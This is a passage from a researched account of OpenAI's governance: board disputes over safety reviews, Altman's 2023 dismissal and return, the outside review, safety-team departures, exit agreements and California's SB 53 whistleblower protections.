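#### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the full board in advance. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees as well as directors and presumably knew, so the people left out were the outside directors. One of them, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took the lack of notice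 as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Shivon Zilis, the go-between in the 2017 talks, was also a director at the time and described a stronger reaction. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but Toner, who has no such tie to Musk, agrees that the board had no warning.

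The launch of ChatGPT may not have looked important beforehand. Toner first said publicly in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of it on Twitter, and readers argued about her account in a forum thread, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*. One comment cited reporting that OpenAI staff had thought of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". It also cited Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, who pointed out that outside developers had been using the underlying model since March 2022. A chief executive might reasonably not brief directors on a new way of using an old model. Whether Altman's silence was odd depends on what he usually told the board. He had less reason to mention ChatGPT if the board met rarely and mostly discussed finances than if it regularly reviewed the company's products.

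When PYMNTS asked about the interview, OpenAI pointed to a statement it had already provided. Toner complained about the lack of notice before ChatGPT's release, but she did not say in the interview that OpenAI had skipped a test.

#### GPT-4 in India

The next dispute, from the same winter, concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed risky releases before they reached users. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, before OpenAI released the model. The outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test during the meeting.

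Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. She may have had this in mind in her 2024 interview, when she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked.

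If Hagey's account is right, the Indian test is the clearest breach of a safety procedure among the three cases, because people outside the two companies used a model before it passed review. But Microsoft ran the test, and the account does not establish when Altman learned that the approval was missing. He could have hidden the problem from the directors, thought it too minor to mention, or not known.

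#### GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave sworn evidence about the third case, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

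Some retellings go further than her claim. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit boards. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His answer assumed that Molo's facts were correct and is not evidence that they were. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, quoting Business Insider, also described witnesses who said products were launched without proper safety reviews.

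Sutskever reported the GPT-4 Turbo incident to the directors in 2023. In his deposition, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the deployment safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Murati's testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman misreported the lawyers' view, but it does not show that GPT-4 Turbo reached users without a review.

Altman answered the accusations of dishonesty in general terms at the trial. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He was denying intent, so the directors could still have been right that they were missing information or that some of what they had was wrong.

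### Sutskever's memo

By the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, still OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He had considered it for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority required four votes, so Sutskever and the three outsiders could remove Altman only if they all agreed.

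Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever also spoke with the other two outside directors, one of whom, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo and sent it only to the three outside directors, using email that disappears after reading because he feared a leak. He testified that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

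On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In one example, according to Sutskever, Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The memo also had a section on the GPT-4 Turbo incident. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination".

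Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, so the memo and her later testimony about GPT-4 Turbo rely largely on the same source and do not independently confirm each other. Sutskever also passed on her claims that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He checked neither claim with anyone else. When asked why he had not spoken to Brockman about Stripe, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

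In the memo, Sutskever had suggested several colleagues for the directors to interview. He did not know whether anyone had followed up on the suggestion, and he never raised it with the other directors. By the time of his deposition in October 2025, he regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was, but had not learned any facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo incident.

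Sutskever at one point supported removing Toner from the board. In October 2023 she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he discussed it with Altman. Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors to push her out over the paper. By her account, this happened in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. The quarrel probably hardened her view of Altman, but it came too late to have started those discussions.

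### The vote and the stated reasons

The four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as the board's chairman. In their announcement on 17 November (OpenAI, 2023), they wrote that they had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job. They gave no example of his lack of candour. Murati would become interim chief executive, and Brockman would keep his job at the company and report to her.

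The directors explained their decision more fully under oath. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. In her 2024 interview, she had conceded that he could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but said that after years of such incidents the four directors had concluded they could not believe what he told them.

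McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure she thought could resist investor pressure. In her testimony, she sorted the board's worries about Altman into three "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that other senior leaders had raised. The directors were hearing that colleagues had started to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

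The directors also had complaints about Altman's financial interests. Toner said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Zilis objected to a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no product yet and in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She thought the idea came "out of left field". She had left the board before the vote, so the directors who dismissed Altman were not the only ones with doubts about conflicts of interest.

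### How the decision came undone

#### An announcement without evidence

The directors had told almost nobody in advance, and their announcement gave outsiders no way to judge the decision. They may have withheld examples to protect Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the evidence and still worked at OpenAI. Withholding them had serious consequences, because employees who had seen nothing wrong had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them probably did not know. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. According to Hagey's article, he expected them to cheer, but he denied this in his deposition.

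Brockman quit the same day. The Information reported three more departures that night, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). One of the three was Pachocki, although Sutskever had cited Altman's treatment of Pachocki as an example in the memo. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than a recording or message from one of the calls.

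The board also lacked support from Mira Murati, whom it had named interim chief executive. Murati told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". But she had supplied much of the material against him, and *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* describes trial evidence that she privately supported the removal at first while also discussing with Altman his possible return. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, soon replaced her.

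#### The talks with Anthropic

During the weekend the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. On a call he joined, Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, and the talks went no further. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

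Toner publicly disputed this. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Sutskever was unsure whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. Both agree that a call took place. A merger would have brought Amodei back to OpenAI as a leader three years after he failed to get the terms he wanted for staying. It would also have given employees loyal to Altman another reason to leave.

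In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'".

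#### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. This gave employees who wanted to follow them a place to go together. In a later message to staff, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to take "all of us" if the attempt to return to OpenAI failed.

More than 750 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors brought back Altman and Brockman and stepped down. Sutskever also signed, three days after the board announced the dismissal. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. When he signed, the other directors lost the support of the person who had started the case against Altman and whose scientific reputation might have persuaded employees to believe it.

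Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Employees who had planned to sell could lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed. Nobody can say how many people signed for that reason. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own stake, but on his lawyer's instructions he declined to say how much it was worth.

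#### Why safety staff signed

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also signed the letter. She told the jury she did so only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to prioritize safety. She believed his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, but she was not endorsing his conduct or the state of the company's safety work.

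Microsoft's offer had made it likely that, without Altman's return, the same researchers would build similar models inside an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit board above it. Someone in Campbell's position was weighing his return against that outcome, not against OpenAI under a more careful leader. A safety researcher could agree with every complaint in Sutskever's memo and still prefer to have Altman back. The near-unanimity of the letter is therefore weak evidence of how many employees thought the directors were wrong about him. Some people may also have signed because nearly everyone around them had, though Campbell did not give that as her reason.

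Campbell was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. She later left OpenAI after it dissolved her team.

### The terms of Altman's return

On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. At the trial Molo questioned him about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people".

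| Issue | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Altman returned; Murati went back to being chief technology officer |
| Brockman | Returned to help Altman run the company |
| Directors who had voted for the dismissal | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| New directors | Bret Taylor as chairman and the economist Larry Summers |
| Altman's and Brockman's board seats | Neither man was on the initial board |
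| Microsoft | A non-voting observer on the board |
| The dismissal itself | An independent review |

The terms come from the messages that OpenAI published when Altman formally returned. He had to make concessions, as one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs for the time being, and Altman had to accept an investigation. But he regained control of the company at once, while the investigation would take months and report to directors who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back.

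Microsoft, which had not had a vote on anything, gained an observer seat that let it attend meetings but not decide anything. Zilis told the court that the crisis had changed her view of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. She recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying because she took it to mean complete control. Nadella has denied the allegation that Microsoft helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. His remark fits Microsoft's ability that weekend to offer all of OpenAI's staff jobs within three days.

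Altman told the staff, "We didn't lose a single employee." He wrote that he had no ill will towards Sutskever and hoped they could keep working together. He said his first priority was to advance OpenAI's research and invest further in its safety work. Neither he nor Taylor announced a change to how the company approved releases.

### The outside review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the report.

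WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that their announcement had accurately described their decision and reasons. But it also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" that the announcement described. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is weaker than finding that the accusations against him were false, since directors may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige them to.

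WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety and security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and partners as causes of Altman's removal. Taylor told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors as Investigation into His Ouster* (2024). He added that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed.

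Outsiders have to take the summary largely on trust. OpenAI commissioned the review, a committee of its board released the summary, and the company had an obvious interest in ending doubts about its chief executive. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director when the board unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. Altman regained his board seat the same day.

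### Whether the conflict was about safety

Murati's testimony supports WilmerHale's finding. She had the most direct evidence of any witness about a false statement on a safety check, but she said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She described the GPT-4 Turbo incident as one example of how he made her job harder. She also testified that after his return he still avoided or delayed controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

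The directors' actions also fit a dispute about trust. They did not name a dangerous model in their announcement, order OpenAI to hold back a product or propose new safety rules. As interim chief executive, they chose the woman who already ran OpenAI's research, product and safety work, and they praised her for it. If they had believed the company was about to release something dangerous, they would probably have done at least one of these things differently.

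McCauley and Toner cared about Altman's honesty partly because of safety. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. She also doubted that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The outside directors did not train or test models themselves, so if Altman said the deployment safety board had approved a feature, they could either believe him or ask for the paperwork, as Toner reportedly did.

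Toner's view of safety testing makes honest reporting even more important. She told the court that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe, and that the deployment safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director can check a clear pass or fail against a document, but when the tests are crude and the results need interpretation, she has to rely much more on the person who reports them.

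These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding if the finding concerns what prompted the dismissal. Directors can believe that every released product is safe and still dismiss a chief executive because they doubt what he will tell them about the next one. Their complaint would then be about candour, but safety would be one reason they cared about candour. OpenAI's summary makes safety's role easy to miss because it lists subjects that did not cause the dismissal. Accounts in which safety-minded directors tried to stop a reckless release overstate the role of safety, since none of the directors' testimony describes such an attempt.

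Other motives had little to do with safety. Sutskever objected to Altman playing executives against one another, and his complaint was partly about his own position. Toner had a board seat to defend. The Startup Fund and Helion raised ordinary questions about conflicts of interest. Most likely, the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and inaccurate reports about safety reviews were one of several causes of that distrust. WilmerHale's full report, or minutes from the meetings at which the directors discussed GPT-4, could show how much those reports influenced the decision.

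### Legal power without support

Altman returned without anyone having to overturn the board's decision in court. WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to dismiss him, and no investor or employee could have forced them to resign. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and let the staff leave. According to what Altman told Musk, they could even have cancelled all equity if safety required it.

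The directors did not control the ability to build AI models, which depended on researchers who could resign together and on computing power that came largely from Microsoft. Toner's answer to the executives shows that at least one director was prepared to consider losing the company. But if the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's reach, and the directors would have kept authority over a nearly empty organisation. This gave even a director who cared only about the mission a strong reason to give in.

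The directors might have fared better if they had lined up a successor who supported the decision, gathered evidence they could publish, and sought assurances from Microsoft. But each step would have meant telling more people, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would end the discussions if he heard of them. Secrecy made the vote possible but left the directors with few allies afterward. They might have needed less secrecy if they had challenged Altman openly and earlier, for example by demanding written proof of every safety approval after the Indian test. If he had refused or answered falsely, they could have shown employees his response as evidence.

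In March 2024 the new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. An employee in Murati's position could now warn the directors without passing screenshots to a colleague. The hotline addresses the board's lack of information, but directors who wanted to dismiss the chief executive would still need enough of the staff to stay.

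## 2024 to 2025: safety staff leave OpenAI and the rules on speaking out change

By March 2024, when OpenAI's new board opened its hotline, researchers on the company's main long-term safety team had spent months asking for more computing power, mostly without success. OpenAI closed that team in May and a second one later in the year, and many of their members left the company. Most of those who left had a strong reason not to say why in public, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel the equity of former employees who criticised it.

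### The 20% promise

OpenAI announced the first team, called Superalignment, in July 2023. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and this team's task was to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. Compute means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers can't experiment on large models without it.

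Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. It would then owe 20 units by July 2027. It could supply five units a year, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. On the slower schedule, the team could be short of compute for three years without OpenAI breaking its promise. One source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said OpenAI never told the team which schedule it intended, or whether it meant 20% every year, which would total 80 units. The promise would also matter less as the company grew, because five units would be only 0.5% of its annual compute if it later used 1,000 units a year.

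About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between reviews, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman in 2023, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled.

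Five of the sources said the compute shortage grew worse after Altman's removal and return. Sutskever never went back to work afterward, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the shortage was not a punishment for Sutskever's vote, though his absence could still have made it harder to fix.

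These sources were anonymous, and most research teams think they deserve more compute. But Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. The quarterly budgets would show how much compute the team received, but not whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because the company could still say that most of it was coming later.

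OpenAI gave a different answer in the summer of 2024, after five US senators asked whether it would honour its compute commitment. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, replied that it would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the company had always meant the compute for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team. Altman also said the promise covered "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

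The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon and Altman. OpenAI had called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it had promised the 20% of compute for aligning superintelligence, and described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If testing ChatGPT counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep the promise with work it would have done anyway. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute the company had provided so far.

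### Two resignations and two closed teams

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". According to TheZvi's summary, Leike also thought OpenAI was neglecting the safety work that its next generation of models would need.

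Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They set out a different approach, which put more weight on "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work about controlling systems that did not yet exist. Researchers can reasonably disagree about this. Testing real models produces evidence sooner, but the methods may fail on a model much more capable than its testers. OpenAI had given that possibility as its reason for creating Superalignment. It now told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them, less than a year into a four-year programme.

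In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish.

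An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were doing similar work on other teams, so his count of people who left does not measure how much research stopped.

The second team, AGI Readiness, studied how OpenAI and the rest of the world should prepare for AGI. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 after difficulties over what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work passed to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not say where the other employees would go.

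Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described its closure to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. OpenAI offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. About half of her team also left, according to Business Insider. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell said it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done". The same article places the end of both AGI Readiness and Superalignment in late 2024, but Kahn's article is better evidence for when Superalignment closed because he reported it as it was happening, in May 2024.

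Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but she testified that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Under cross-examination she also accepted that commercial AI products required huge amounts of computing power, though she thought OpenAI's mission did not necessarily require it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. In the spring of 2024, it was preparing GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o), a new model for ChatGPT, for a May launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic harm to meet that date. The Post also reported that, before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

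The safety tests for GPT-4 Omni took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", although its preparedness team, which ran the tests, acknowledged that the schedule was compressed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

None of the three people named a test that OpenAI skipped or a danger that it missed. In the assessment it published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk, which was low enough for release under its rules at the time. Both sides could be right, because a team can complete every required test in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. OpenAI's rules required testing but did not guarantee the testers a minimum amount of time, so the executives who chose the launch date also decided how thorough the testing could be.

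The complaint arose again in 2025 about newer models. The Financial Times, as summarised by Windows Central, reported that OpenAI's own testers and outside groups had received "just days" for their evaluations. One of the newspaper's sources described the tests as less thorough than before.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (is earned) over several years. Workers normally expect to keep vested equity when they leave. OpenAI gave departing employees a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who signed and later criticised OpenAI in public could lose their vested equity, and even acknowledging that the clause existed was a breach. OpenAI also told employees that they would forfeit this equity if they refused to sign.

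The promise had no end date, and a former employee who kept it could not explain their silence. Journalists or lawmakers who got no comment when they asked why someone had resigned could not tell whether that person had no complaint or had signed an agreement.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. TheZvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* reported that the equity he gave up was 85% of his family's net worth. For a hypothetical researcher whose household has $2 million, that would be $1.7 million in vested equity, with $300,000 in everything else. The researcher would have had three options under the old terms.

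| Choice on leaving | Vested equity | Freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep quiet | Keeps $1.7 million | None |
| Sign and speak anyway | Keeps it unless OpenAI cancels it | Only by breaking the agreement |
| Refuse to sign | Loses $1.7 million | Yes, but still bound by confidentiality |

A researcher who thought OpenAI was 10% likely to enforce the clause would expect to lose an average of $170,000 by signing and then speaking, far less than by refusing to sign. But the researcher could not estimate that chance well, and few families would risk most of their savings on a guess. Refusing was costly even for someone with serious concerns, because their family would bear the whole cost of a warning that mostly benefited the public. Kokotajlo also still had a duty of confidentiality, so giving up his equity let him state his opinion of OpenAI but not publish its secrets.

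#### What OpenAI withdrew

Vox, a news site, reported the terms in May 2024. Altman responded that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and he invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him. Vox then published incorporation documents for the company that held the employees' equity. The documents gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. He may have signed without noticing those clauses, but his signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision.

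That month, OpenAI voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions for cancelling equity. In his July letter to the senators, Kwon pledged that OpenAI would not enforce the old non-disparagement agreements, except against former employees who had negotiated a promise that OpenAI would not criticise them in return.

OpenAI's equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell it only in a tender offer, an occasional sale arranged by the company. The five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI in a letter published by his office to remove any other provisions that could penalise people who spoke out, such as a power to exclude them from these sales. OpenAI answered that it would not cancel vested equity. The hypothetical researcher could therefore keep equity worth $1.7 million on paper and still worry about being unable to sell it.

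Whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted reports to the authorities. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley followed up by asking for copies of the revised agreements and how often employees had asked permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). A requirement to ask permission would have warned OpenAI of a complaint before a regulator received it, whereas a non-disparagement clause mainly protects a company's reputation.

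### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct.

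They asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, and a workplace where staff could criticise their employer openly. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. A company would have good reasons to resist this, because an employee could misjudge whether the other channels had failed, and a leaked safety document could help someone misuse a model.

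Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the letter when they wrote to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers. They said that the signatories as a group had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words closely match the reason Kokotajlo gave for his own resignation, and the other signatories may not all have agreed. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) described the separate inquiry by Schatz's group, which asked how OpenAI checked its progress on its safety commitments.

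### What California's law protects

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed it. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the company's objections did "not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill. Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

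SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest projects reach. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

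An employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The second ground may be easier to use, because the law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. A tester who learned that OpenAI had skipped a test required by its framework could report the breach without proving that the model was dangerous.

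The protection therefore depends partly on what a company puts in its framework. If the company promises a test but not a minimum time for it, a tester in the GPT-4o team's position may have no breach to report. The 20% promise would be even harder to base a report on, because OpenAI made it in a blog post and described it too loosely for anyone to prove a violation.

Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. If this rule had applied to OpenAI in 2022, its outside directors might have learned of the Indian test of GPT-4 through a formal report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment,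 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The law leaves out much of what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. It does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, publishes a document or talks to an outside safety evaluator. Its definition of a covered employee excludes contractors and may also exclude a product engineer who notices a safety problem. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting illegal conduct, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. A federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, covered contractors as well as employees.

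Employees with a legal right to report concerns can still fear losing their jobs. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their dismissal would discourage others from raising concerns. OpenAI disputed this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

### What the departures can show

A resignation is strongest as evidence when the person gives a specific reason that others can check. Leike's meets that standard fairly well, because he complained about compute and several other people described the refused requests. Kokotajlo's is good evidence that he had lost trust in OpenAI. He gave up a great deal to be free to say so, so he was unlikely to be just repeating a fashionable criticism. His resignation is weaker evidence that OpenAI was close to AGI or that its leaders would handle AGI badly.

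Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and technical work, and he wrote that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. This contradicts Leike's account, though the two men had held different jobs and may have seen different parts of the company. Leike had also gone to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence. Better offers and dissatisfaction are hard to separate in such cases, because a researcher who cannot get enough chips at one lab may be drawn to a rival that promises more.

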